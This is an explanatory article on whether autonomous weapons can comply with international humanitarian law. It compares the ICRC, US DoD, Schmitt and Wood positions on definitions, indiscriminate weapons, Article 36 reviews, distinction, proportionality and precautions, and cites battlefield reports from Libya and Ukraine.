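# Whether autonomous weapons can comply with international humanitarian law

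## The law of armed conflict and the weapons in question

An autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once a person has activated it. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight. Lawyers, governments and campaign groups have disputed since at least 2012 whether autonomous weapons can comply with it. No treaty deals with these weapons by name, although several restrict landmines, which are their simplest form. States agree that existing law covers autonomous weapons but disagree about how much it permits. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which governments discuss these weapons in Geneva, reaffirmed in 2019 that existing law applies, and the United Nations General Assembly did the same in 2023 and 2024.

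### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons for use in international talks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Two of the main candidates are very similar. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025, since revised), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to promote and strengthen IHL, covers weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention after activation. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator.

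Neither definition requires artificial intelligence, so a weapon with a simple trigger qualifies if no person intervenes between the trigger and the strike. The US definition also covers weapons that an operator can halt but that will fire if the operator does nothing. The Pentagon calls these "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons.

Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, is an example of the weapons these definitions cover. It is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. The Harpy's targets are enemy radars. A commander picks the area and the crew launches the munition. The launch is the activation, after which the weapon needs no further human input. As the munition circles, its sensor picks up radio emissions from the ground. Software compares them with a target profile, which is a stored general pattern of enemy radar emissions.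 When a signal fits the pattern, the munition dives and explodes.

The commander in this example chose a kind of object, a place and a period, but not that particular radar. According to the ICRC, users of such weapons do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will fall. If the enemy moves the radar next to a school after the launch, the munition will still dive unless someone is watching and can stop it, because its target profile is made up of radio signals and contains nothing about schools. Much of the legal difficulty comes from this gap between activation and strike.

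Other weapons use a lot of automation but fall outside the definition. The standard example is the "fire and forget" missile, which locks on to an enemy aircraft that a pilot has picked out and then steers itself. The Pentagon calls the missile semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. The ICRC also excludes weapons whose only autonomy is in navigating or in locking on to a target already defined.

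The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is not always clear. Some homing missiles lock on only after launch, when the seeker in the nose switches on. The Department of Defense still counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the targets they chose. An operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of one model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a case that the department's definition does not resolve. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks across the area, it is doubtful that a person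 selected the targets.

Software that only advises a commander is also outside the ICRC's definition, even when it proposes targets. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the Pentagon's definition should cover programs that combine sensor feeds, assign targets and direct drones, because targets are increasingly chosen there. They were responding to a June 2026 White House order that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive. Their proposal matters most for software that would order strikes without human approval, though such software arguably meets the directive's 2023 wording already. Where an officer still decides on each target, the legal questions instead concern how far that officer may rely on the software's advice.

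### Weapons already in use

Most of the autonomous weapons that armed forces have used openly are defensive. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt 2013) names two that US forces had operated for many years, Aegis at sea and Patriot on land, both built to stop missiles that arrive at short notice. It also names Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets. Close-in weapon systems protect a single warship from incoming threats at the last moment. The crew sets parameters such as speed and altitude, and the gun can fire by itself at anything inbound that fits them. Active protection systems similarly defend vehicles against incoming projectiles. The Pentagon normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, but it exempts supervised systems that defend crewed platforms and bases against objects.

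Some loitering munitions, such as the Harpy, use the same principle for attack. Mines use it in its simplest form. A soldier lays the mine and leaves, and the target profile may be just a certain weight on a pressure plate, so a farmer can set it off as easily as an infantryman. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, but the US directive does not apply to them.

The ICRC reports that armed forces now typically use autonomous weapons only against missiles and other projectiles, radars, warships and similar things. These are military objectives by nature, unlike a house that becomes a target because soldiers are firing from it. Most of the weapons operate only where there are no civilians, or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and human operators supervise almost all of them in real time and can intervene. The main exception is mines, which armed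 forces have used with far fewer limits. The harm to civilians led states to write treaties specifically against them.

This picture is reassuring, but the only work the ICRC cites for it is a working paper from February 2015, long before the present drone war in Ukraine. The ICRC itself sees the limits loosening. It points to the rapid spread of AI in targeting, the development of swarms, and armed forces' use of these weapons against a wider range of targets and in more situations, including offensively.

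Some of the existing restraint also comes from procedure, which a military can change faster than it can build a weapon. The US company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. An operator must still approve each strike, according to Just Security, which relies on a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. The same drone could therefore count as semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on its orders. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. Investment in the field is also growing. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon wants a new command for unmanned forces to begin operating by October 2027. However, an unmanned weapon need not select its own targets,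 so the plan is only a sign of military interest.

### Reports from the battlefield

Firm evidence that a weapon selected its own target in combat is scarce. The best-known early case is from Libya, where a 2021 United Nations report described government forces using the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, with no data link to an operator, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous, but its manufacturer disputes this.

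Since then most of the reports have come from Ukraine. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published details of a Russian strike drone, the V2U. Kohanets, citing this material in the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, reported that the drone uses onboard AI to search for and select targets. It navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, which makes it less dependent on satellite navigation. Operators can also fly it manually. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) repeated the claims with the proviso "If these reports are true". The V2U still meets both definitions despite its manual mode, but its capabilities alone do not show whether a person was steering it on a given flight.

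In a more serious case on 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone heading for a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian agency report that draws on The New York Times, Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage from this attack and several others and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the drone's final target. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) adds that the drone carried a small Nvidia computer. The physical evidence makes this stronger than a claim about a drone's specifications, but the conclusion still comes from one side in the war.

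Ukraine faces a similar allegation. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian forces tested drones near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers with no human oversight after their crews switched them to a "Terminator mode". If true, this would be a case of autonomous weapons aimed at people, the use that worries the ICRC most.

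Weapons in ordinary use at the front appear to be less autonomous. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, found in mid-2025 that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and strike targets entirely by themselves. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the target groups on their screens, and the drones could carry on if they lost the signal. Specialists describe even the Russian systems inconsistently. Bondar and Mande write in CSIS's paper on definitions that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", but later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

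### The rules that apply

IHL comes from treaties, which bind the states that join them, and from custom, which is general practice that states accept as law. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect people such as the wounded, prisoners and civilians in enemy hands. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that covers wars between states. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol. The United States is not, but it accepts many of the Protocol's rules as custom. Custom also supplies most of the rules on attacks in civil wars, where it binds armed groups as well as governments.

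Three of these rules carry most of the argument about autonomous weapons:

- **Distinction** (Article 48, with Articles 51 and 52). Those who fight must direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Combatants gain protection when they are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, because they are surrendering, captured or helpless from wounds or sickness.
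- **Proportionality** (Article 51(5)(b)). An attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the attacker should expect harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test looks at what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a violation.
- **Precautions in attack** (Article 57). Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target and to reduce harm to civilians, and must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful.

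All three also exist in customary law, so they bind states that have not joined the Protocol. The duties fall on people. Article 57 places several of its precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC concludes that human commanders and combatants must determine whether an attack is lawful and must answer for the result. In the Harpy example, the commander has to be satisfied that attacking the radar would be lawful, given whatever may be near it, before anyone knows which radar the weapon will strike.

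### Two separate questions

Lawyers ask whether a weapon is unlawful in itself and, separately, whether a particular use of it is unlawful. Schmitt illustrates the difference with a rifle and a biological weapon. A rifle is a lawful weapon, but using it to shoot a civilian is unlawful. A biological weapon is unlawful even if it is used only against enemy troops.

The distinction between an unlawful weapon and an unlawful use of a weapon also applies to autonomous weapons. A munition that homes on radars may be lawful to use against warships on the open sea. If a commander launches it over a city where its target profile also fits a civilian airport's radar, the attack may be unlawful, but the munition remains a lawful weapon. The munition itself would be unlawful only if it failed a stricter test, for example because no one could direct it at a specific military objective at all.

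If autonomous weapons are unlawful in themselves, states may not use them anywhere. If only particular uses are unlawful, commanders may keep the weapons but must choose carefully when to use them. Schmitt's main complaint against the campaign for a ban is that it conflates these two cases. He adds that if the weapons could not meet the legal standards, customary law would already forbid them, even without a new treaty. The ICRC also makes this distinction and agrees that existing law already rules out some autonomous weapons, but it still wants a treaty to specify the limits for those who build and use them.

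The dispute took its present form in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*. It concluded that fully autonomous weapons could not meet the standards of IHL and called for a ban. Schmitt, then at the US Naval War College, replied in 2013 that the lawfulness of each system and each use must be judged separately, and that a ban was premature because no such weapon had "left the drawing board". The Harpy made that last claim questionable even then. In May 2021 the ICRC recommended new binding rules that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

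## Indiscriminate weapons and legal reviews under Article 36

Several treaties ban particular kinds of weapon, whether or not the weapon picks its own targets. A drone that sprays nerve gas, for example, is illegal because of the gas. Customary law also forbids weapons that cause soldiers suffering with no military purpose, such as bombs whose fragments surgeons will struggle to find. Autonomy seldom matters here because, as Schmitt notes, the rule concerns what a weapon does to the person it hits, not how it engages them. If autonomy alone makes a weapon illegal, it probably does so under a different rule, which bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature.

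### Weapons that nobody can aim or contain

Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and two of its clauses concern the weapon used. Clause (b) covers a weapon that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective", and clause (c) covers one whose effects "cannot be limited as required by this Protocol". Customary law contains the same two tests, which the ICRC and Schmitt both treat as bans on the weapon itself. Clause (a) covers an attacker who could aim at a military objective but does not, which is an unlawful use of a lawful weapon.

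Disease is the standard example under clause (c). An attacker may infect only enemy soldiers at first but cannot control whom those soldiers infect. Schmitt adds the autonomous example of a program that searches for computer networks shared by soldiers and civilians and attacks them with malware. The malware could be indiscriminate if its design made it likely to spread into civilian networks and cause injury or physical damage.

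Most of the dispute about autonomous weapons concerns clause (b) and what it means to direct a weapon at something. The standard changes with technology. According to Schmitt, many of the bombs dropped from high altitude in the Second World War would count as indiscriminate today because weapons are now more accurate.

### The Scud missile and the empty desert

Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* that fully autonomous weapons could not sense or interpret the difference between soldiers and civilians. Schmitt answers that a weapon can lack this ability completely and still be lawful. His first example is the Scud, a missile that Iraq repeatedly launched towards cities during the Gulf War of 1990–91. These attacks were unlawful because the missiles were too inaccurate to reliably hit any of the military objectives in the cities. The missile itself was lawful because Iraq could have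 used it against troops in open desert. Some Scuds did hit very large military installations without seriously endangering civilians.

Schmitt then applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. Some battlefields contain no civilians, such as a remote desert where tanks have gathered, or the high seas far from shipping routes. A weapon that cannot tell a tank from a civilian truck endangers no civilians there, so it has at least one lawful use. Using the same weapon along a road with both military and civilian traffic could be unlawful, but that would restrict its use without making the weapon itself unlawful. He concludes that an autonomous weapon is very unlikely to be unlawful in itself.

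The comparison with the Scud is imperfect. A missile crew chooses the target and can roughly estimate how far from it the missile will land. An autonomous weapon selects targets from whatever it encounters, and a mobile one may travel a long way before encountering anything. Schmitt addresses part of this problem by requiring that, if a weapon cannot tell civilians from combatants, it must be possible to keep it out of areas where civilians are, either because its range is short or because an operator can program the boundary. A time limit can serve the same purpose.

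Schmitt also accepts that an anti-personnel weapon designed for cities, where fighters and civilians regularly mix, is indiscriminate by nature if it cannot tell them apart. An urban robot with the failings that Human Rights Watch described would therefore be illegal under his own test.

Schmitt doubts that real weapons will have those failings. Sensors can already measure an object's shape, size and speed, identify its type of propulsion and intercept its radio signals. People also make mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew close by two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. These cases are good evidence that people misidentify targets, even with better data in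 front of them, but weaker evidence that machines would do better, because detecting that an aircraft is climbing is much easier than recognizing an airliner.

### How much failure the ban tolerates

Schmitt and the ICRC disagree about in how many settings a weapon must be capable of lawful use. Schmitt holds that an autonomous weapon complies with the ban on weapons that cannot be aimed if an attacker could use it with discrimination in at least one setting within its intended use. The ICRC requires that the weapon be capable of lawful use "in all of the normal or expected circumstances", so a weapon fails if lawful use is impossible in even one of them.

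The table applies both tests to a weapon that its users can employ discriminately in open desert but not in a town.

| Where the armed forces mean to use it | Schmitt's test | The ICRC's test |
|---|---|---|
| Desert only | Lawful weapon | Lawful weapon |
| Town only | Unlawful weapon | Unlawful weapon |
| Desert and town | Lawful weapon, but unlawful to use in town | Unlawful weapon |

The tests give different results only for the weapon meant for both settings. The armed forces may be able to avoid this problem by approving the weapon for the desert alone and enforcing that limit, since fighting in towns would then no longer be an expected circumstance. The choice of test matters more when a government wants a general-purpose weapon, or when its soldiers are likely to ignore the restriction.

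The treaty states neither formula. Clause (b) covers a weapon that "cannot" be directed at a specific objective. On an ordinary reading, this fits Schmitt's view better, since soldiers can direct the weapon in the desert. The ICRC's test would also seem to prohibit some common weapons, such as an unguided rocket that an army expects to fire both at open ground and into towns.

The ICRC's phrase has a precedent in the drafting of the Protocol. As Schmitt himself records, a committee report on Article 36 explained that a state reviewing a weapon must consider its "normal or expected use". But this describes what a reviewer has to examine, and it does not follow that a weapon that is unlawful in one setting is unlawful in every other.

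### Opaque weapons, learning weapons and swarms

Schmitt's desert example assumes that the user knows roughly what the weapon will do. The ICRC argues that some autonomous weapons fail the ban because their users cannot know this. For a strike to go as intended, the target profile must describe only military objectives and the sensor must pick up the right information. The software or fuse must then respond to it correctly, and the munition must hit what the software selected. An opaque or "black box" system may prevent its user from understanding, predicting or explaining the result. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to "blind firing". Its user cannot direct it at a specific military objective or control its effects, so it fails both clauses.

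Machine learning makes the problem worse if the software can change after an attack has begun. Suppose the Harpy could revise its target profile in flight. A commander might launch it to attack air defence radars, and the profile might come to include the radar of a civilian airport. The commander's judgement at activation would then have been based on a target profile that the weapon no longer used.

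The ICRC extends the argument to complex swarms. Drones that coordinate may show emergent behaviour, which arises from their interaction and which nobody programmed into any one of them. Developers can forecast this behaviour only as probabilities, and only for the conditions they anticipated. The ICRC finds it hard to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such a weapon, and concludes that complex swarms using machine learning would likely be indiscriminate by nature.

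The argument that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate has to rest on how they behave in conditions their developers did not anticipate, which are common in war. Probabilistic behavior alone is not enough, because artillery shells also land in a statistical spread and are lawful. An artillery crew has a fair idea of how wind affects a shell, but the operator of a swarm may have no comparable knowledge of how it will react to an unfamiliar decoy.

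Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that unpredictability does not make a technology unlawful. He argues that distinction governs attacks, not weapons. A bomb cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, so the people who use it are responsible for directing it properly. Commanders can make an autonomous weapon more predictable by restricting what it may engage or by choosing different ordnance. For Wood, a system must be "predictable enough for a particular mission", so a less predictable system will have fewer lawful missions.

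Wood illustrates his view with a hypothetical enemy command centre in a city, containing soldiers and between five and ten civilian staff. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in a small autonomous drone with a gun. The drone recognizes uniforms reliably but is less good at recognizing weapons. It may mistake a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to shoot three to five of the civilians. Wood holds that both weapons comply with distinction because the attacker directs each one at the command centre. He adds that the attacker would have to choose the drone because it is expected to kill fewer civilians.

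Much depends on what counts as the target. For Wood, it is the building, and the drone merely carries out a process that the attacker started. The ICRC treats each strike on a person or object that the weapon selects as a separate attack, for which the human user is responsible. On that view, the cleaner with the mop is the target of an attack, not a bystander killed in an attack on the building. Wood's reading fits how lawyers treat bombs, but it is less convincing for a weapon that picks out individuals, as the drone does when it shoots the cleaner for matching its target profile.

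The example also assumes that the attacker knows the drone's error rate, which users of an opaque weapon may not know. Wood accepts that autonomous weapons must be reliable and that their users must be able to make defensible assessments of the weapons' effects. A weapon so unpredictable that no mission could meet this condition would be indiscriminate by nature even on Schmitt's test. The remaining disagreement is about how many real systems are that unpredictable. On this question, the ICRC relies on its own 2019 reports about AI and does not name a particular weapon.

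The ICRC also groups together the abilities to predict and to explain a weapon's behavior, though users can have the first without the second. If engineers have measured how often a neural network mistakes a bus for a tank, a commander could predict its performance in conditions like those of the tests, even if nobody can explain how it recognizes either. An explanation would help to show whether that performance will hold elsewhere, but Article 51(4) requires only that users can direct the weapon and limit its effects. If the ICRC means that every output must be explainable, its standard goes beyond the treaty's wording.

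### What Article 36 requires

When a party to Additional Protocol I studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 requires it to determine whether the Protocol, or any other international rule that binds the party, would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Means of warfare are weapons and weapon systems, and methods are how forces use them. Schmitt's example of a method is a siege in which several autonomous weapons target all the vehicles entering or leaving a populated area.

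Article 36 binds only parties to the Protocol, so Russia and Ukraine must review the new drones they field, but the United States and Israel have no such duty under the treaty. Schmitt argues that customary law still requires every state to review a new weapon before using it, though it does not require the reviews during study and development that Article 36 does. He finds no consensus that custom requires reviews of methods of warfare.

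Human Rights Watch had suggested that states disagree about whether Article 36 reflects custom. Schmitt's support for his view is fairly weak, since he cites two non-binding expert manuals, one of which he edited. The ICRC reaches a similar result by reasoning that the general duty to respect IHL includes a duty to determine whether one's weapons can be used lawfully. This argument would cover armed groups as well as states.

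Article 36 does not prescribe a procedure. A 2011 US Air Force instruction, which Schmitt quotes, sets out the questions for the reviewing lawyer:

1. Does a treaty or customary rule that binds the United States specifically prohibit or restrict this weapon?
2. If no rule prohibits it, is the weapon calculated to cause superfluous injury?
3. Can users direct the weapon at a specific military objective? If not, will it by nature affect military and civilian targets without distinction?

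The Harpy would probably pass an Article 36 review. No treaty specifically bans munitions that home in on radars, and nothing suggests that its explosive causes unusual injuries. Its users can direct it at radars if its sensor and target profile work as intended.

### Whether reviewers must apply the targeting rules

The Air Force questions do not cover proportionality or precautions in attack. Schmitt thinks this is correct because both depend on circumstances such as how many civilians are nearby and how much the target matters at the time, which a lawyer reviewing a prototype does not know. He allows an exception for a weapon that will inevitably harm civilians to a predictable extent, such as malware written for one particular attack, because the reviewer can then assess proportionality in advance.

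The wording of Article 36 gives some support to a wider review because it covers any prohibition in the Protocol, including the ban on disproportionate attacks. The practical argument is stronger. A lawyer reviewing a rifle can leave the soldier to apply the targeting rules, because the soldier sees the target before firing. The designers of an autonomous weapon make some of the relevant choices long before an attack, when they decide what the target profile includes and what confidence level the software must reach before it fires. If the review leaves out those choices, a lawyer may never examine them.

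The ICRC wants reviewers to anticipate how the weapon will operate and to assess whether it meets IHL's requirements before and after an attack. They can do this only if the weapon is understandable, predictable and explainable. The ICRC expects a rigorous review to stop some autonomous weapons and limit others.

Schmitt is right that nobody can decide whether a strike will be proportionate before its circumstances are known, but a reviewer can check whether the weapon would let a commander make that judgement. A commander cannot do so near civilians if nobody has measured the weapon's error rate or if the weapon may leave the approved area. Schmitt already requires a similar check when he insists that a weapon that cannot discriminate must be one that can be confined to a given area. A reviewer could also check the error rate and the means of calling off an attack without guessing at the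 circumstances of a future battle.

A smaller dispute concerns the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899 and preserves the protection of "the principles of humanity" in cases that treaties do not cover. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC want reviewers to consider it. Schmitt regards the clause as a fallback for gaps in the law and thinks modern treaties and custom leave few gaps.

### Testing, software changes and secrecy

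A review depends on evidence about how the weapon behaves, which is hard to obtain in peacetime. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war, where enemies may hack them, feed them false signals or deceive their sensors. They may also interact with other weapons in unforeseen ways. A recognition rate measured on a quiet test range may therefore be misleading. The Pentagon's 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, as Schmitt quotes it, required tests under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. It also required the standard of proof to match the possible consequences of an unintended strike or a loss of control.

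Software changes can also make an earlier review obsolete. Schmitt and the ICRC agree that a significant modification requires a new review, and the ICRC applies this to machine learning that changes how a weapon selects or engages targets. Lawyers can review updates released between missions, although the work may be slow, but they cannot review a change that happens during an attack. To meet this duty, a state would have to freeze the relevant software before launch or test in advance the full range within which it can change.

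Outsiders can seldom tell how well states conduct these reviews, because Article 36 does not require states to publish the results and few do. More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but only a small minority are known to have a regular review procedure. The ICRC considers reviews essential but no substitute for agreed international limits, partly because states interpret the existing rules differently. For example, two careful reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the weapon meant for both desert and town if one applied Schmitt's test and the other applied the ICRC's.

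### US practice under Directive 3000.09

The United States has one of the better documented systems of legal review. According to Schmitt, US policy is to review all weapons, their delivery systems and any significant modification of them. An autonomous weapon needs one legal review before formal development and another before fielding, as well as approvals from senior officials.

The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 also required an autonomous weapon that needed this approval to finish its engagements within the time its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for further input. The weapon's controls had to show trained operators what it was doing and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules concern use as well as design, so US policy already covers more than the Air Force's three legal questions.

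The Department of Defense replaced that version on 25 January 2023. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart for approvals and a working group on autonomous weapons, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits on development. Garamone (2023) explained in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that commanders and operators must still use these weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

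The Pentagon may have revised the directive again since 2023, but the 2023 version is the latest one confirmed. The White House order of 5 June 2026 set an early September deadline for an update and, according to CSIS, also requires a review of the directive every year. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the existing directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI, which a new version could add. A more permissive directive would change only US policy, and the customary ban on indiscriminate weapons would still bind the United States.

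## Distinction, proportionality and precautions in use

Commanders can still use a weapon unlawfully after it passes legal review. Most people who fire a weapon know what they are aiming at and can apply the rules on attacks to that target. The user of an autonomous weapon has to apply the same rules at activation, before knowing what it will strike, or when and where, which makes distinction, proportionality and precautions harder to apply.

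The ICRC concludes that users must judge in advance that any strike the weapon could make would be lawful, whatever triggers it and wherever and whenever it happens while the weapon is active. They must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike. A commander who launches a Harpy for six hours over a coastal district, for example, must consider where radars and civilians might move during that time. The ICRC thinks users can make this judgment only if strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings keep the number of possible outcomes small.

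Taken literally, a duty to ensure that every possible strike is lawful would rule out almost any weapon, since any sensor can fail. The reference to foreseeable changes suggests a more workable standard. Schmitt likewise holds that IHL requires reasonableness and does not require perfection of people or machines.

### When an attack begins

Many of the rules apply to "attacks", which Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence against the adversary. For a weapon that can strike several times, it is unclear whether each strike is a separate attack or the whole operation is one, and whether the attack begins at activation or only when the sensor finds a match.

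The ICRC treats each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack that begins at activation, though it acknowledges that views differ. It reasons mainly that people must make the legal judgements and can do so only before activation. It also cites the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, under which several duties that normally apply to attacks arise when soldiers lay a mine.

The first reason will not persuade anyone who thinks that software can carry out some of the checks. The mine protocol gives more independent support, although it covers only a few kinds of weapon. What counts as an attack affects a commander's legal duties. If an attack began only when the sensor found a match, a commander could argue that there was no duty to verify the target at launch, and there might be nobody able to verify it later. If the whole operation were one attack, the commander could offset civilian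 harm from one strike against the military gains from another.

### Tanks and requisitioned trucks

Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank contributes by nature. A hill may do so by location, a hotel by use while troops are staying there, and a bridge by purpose when enemy forces are about to cross it. A civilian truck that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while the army uses it that way.

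Target profiles work much better for tanks than for requisitioned trucks. Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that, when the aim is to destroy equipment in wars between regular armies, distinguishing lawful targets is often just a matter of recognizing objects. But a requisitioned truck looks the same before, during and after its military use. The ICRC warns that a weapon meant for such trucks could easily strike similar ones carrying fleeing civilians. A weapon that looks for the signature of a military submarine is less likely to hit a merchant ship. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature.

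This limit would reduce the need for judgement but not remove it. A tank that its crew abandoned a week ago still matches the target profile, but destroying it may offer no military advantage.

### How much doubt a weapon may tolerate

Schmitt proposes to handle uncertain identification with a programmable doubt threshold. The weapon's software would assign values to what its sensors detect and calculate the likelihood that an object is a lawful target. If the remaining doubt exceeded a level set by human operators, the weapon would not fire.

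An attack can be lawful despite some doubt about the target. In Schmitt's reading, the law forbids an attack when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in similar circumstances. A reasonable attacker considers the available information, the danger to friendly forces, the value of the target and the chance of another opportunity. Operators may therefore accept more doubt in the middle of a battle than in a quiet area. If they set the weapon to fire despite an unreasonable degree of doubt, the attack is indiscriminate. Article 52(3) adds a presumption that objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses, are not in military use, although experts disagree about whether it is also customary law.

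Schmitt concedes that choosing the threshold is harder than calculating the doubt. The ICRC objects that the definition of a military objective requires judgements about context and values that no formula can fully capture. Winter (2020) goes further in *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction*, concluding that using autonomous weapons based on the technology of the time would be unlawful. He accepts that machines may already observe and recognize things better than people, but finds their judgement much more limited.

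Winter's conclusion depends on the technology of 2020, and AI has advanced a great deal since. It is also too broad if a person can exercise the necessary judgement beforehand. A commander who sends a weapon against tanks in an empty desert has already dealt with most of the problem of distinction. Winter's argument is stronger for places where the weapon itself must tell military objects from civilian ones.

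A hypothetical example shows how much it matters where a weapon is used. Suppose a weapon fires on 95% of the military trucks it encounters and mistakenly fires on 2% of similar civilian trucks. It encounters each truck once and has enough ammunition for all of them.

| Setting | Military trucks present | Civilian trucks present | Strikes on military trucks | Strikes on civilian trucks | Civilian share of strikes |
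|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test range | 400 | 400 | 380 | 8 | 2% |
| Busy road | 20 | 400 | 19 | 8 | 30% |
| Closed military zone | 20 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 0% |

The weapon is equally good at recognizing trucks in all three settings. On the road, 8 of its 27 strikes hit civilian trucks because they greatly outnumber military trucks there. A commander who knew only that 98% of strikes on the test range were correct would badly underestimate the danger to civilians on the road.

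A stricter doubt threshold would spare more civilian trucks but let more military trucks escape. Suppose it made the weapon fire on 80% of military trucks and 0.25% of civilian trucks. On the road it would then hit 16 military trucks and one civilian truck, which is three fewer military trucks and seven fewer civilian trucks than before.

The ICRC would call the original attack on the road indiscriminate. It considers an attack indiscriminate whenever users activate a weapon against a type of military vehicle but could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes, or do not know what else could trigger the weapon.

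Wood disagrees. He describes an anti-tank weapon that may also strike civilian construction vehicles, and argues that this possibility alone does not make an attack unlawful. Destroying the tanks may be critical, there may be no more discriminate weapon available, and the risk to civilians may not outweigh the military advantage.

Wood in effect treats the mistaken strikes as incidental harm, as he does in his command centre example. The same objection applies here, because the weapon selects each civilian vehicle and fires at it. But the ICRC's rule would be too strict if any foreseeable error counted, since soldiers also foreseeably misidentify some vehicles. Schmitt's test falls between Wood's approach and the ICRC's rule, and a reasonable attacker would surely hesitate if 30% of the strikes were likely to hit civilian trucks.

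### Estimating civilian harm

Proportionality requires forecasting both civilian harm and military advantage. Armed forces already forecast civilian harm with a method called collateral damage estimation. As Schmitt describes it, planners estimate the number of civilian casualties from the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack, the materials of nearby buildings and the likelihood that civilians are inside. The higher the estimate, the more senior the commander who must approve the attack. The commander decides whether the harm would be excessive, because the method does not weigh it against the expected military advantage.

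Schmitt sees no great obstacle to programming a weapon to make such estimates, because the existing method already relies heavily on algorithms. If the weapon cannot satisfactorily identify an object near the target, it must count the object as civilian.

The ICRC says that attackers must also consider foreseeable indirect harm, which is a particular concern in cities. An estimate of civilian harm based only on blast and nearby buildings could miss harm to patients at a distant hospital that loses its water supply when a strike breaks a main.

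### Why a preset ceiling can go out of date

Military advantage is harder to program because it depends on the state of the war. Schmitt notes that an attack on a command centre may justify five expected civilian deaths early in a conflict but offers less advantage once the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops offers more advantage than destroying the same tank far from the front. A sensor that detects the tank usually cannot show what destroying it would contribute to the commander's plan.

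Schmitt's solution is a ceiling on civilian harm for each kind of target. A person decides in advance how much expected harm would be acceptable for destroying a tank, for example, and operators can change the figure as the fighting develops. Schmitt says the base figure must be very conservative. Software could then raise it for a concentration of tanks, or adjust it according to whether a tank is moving towards or away from the front.

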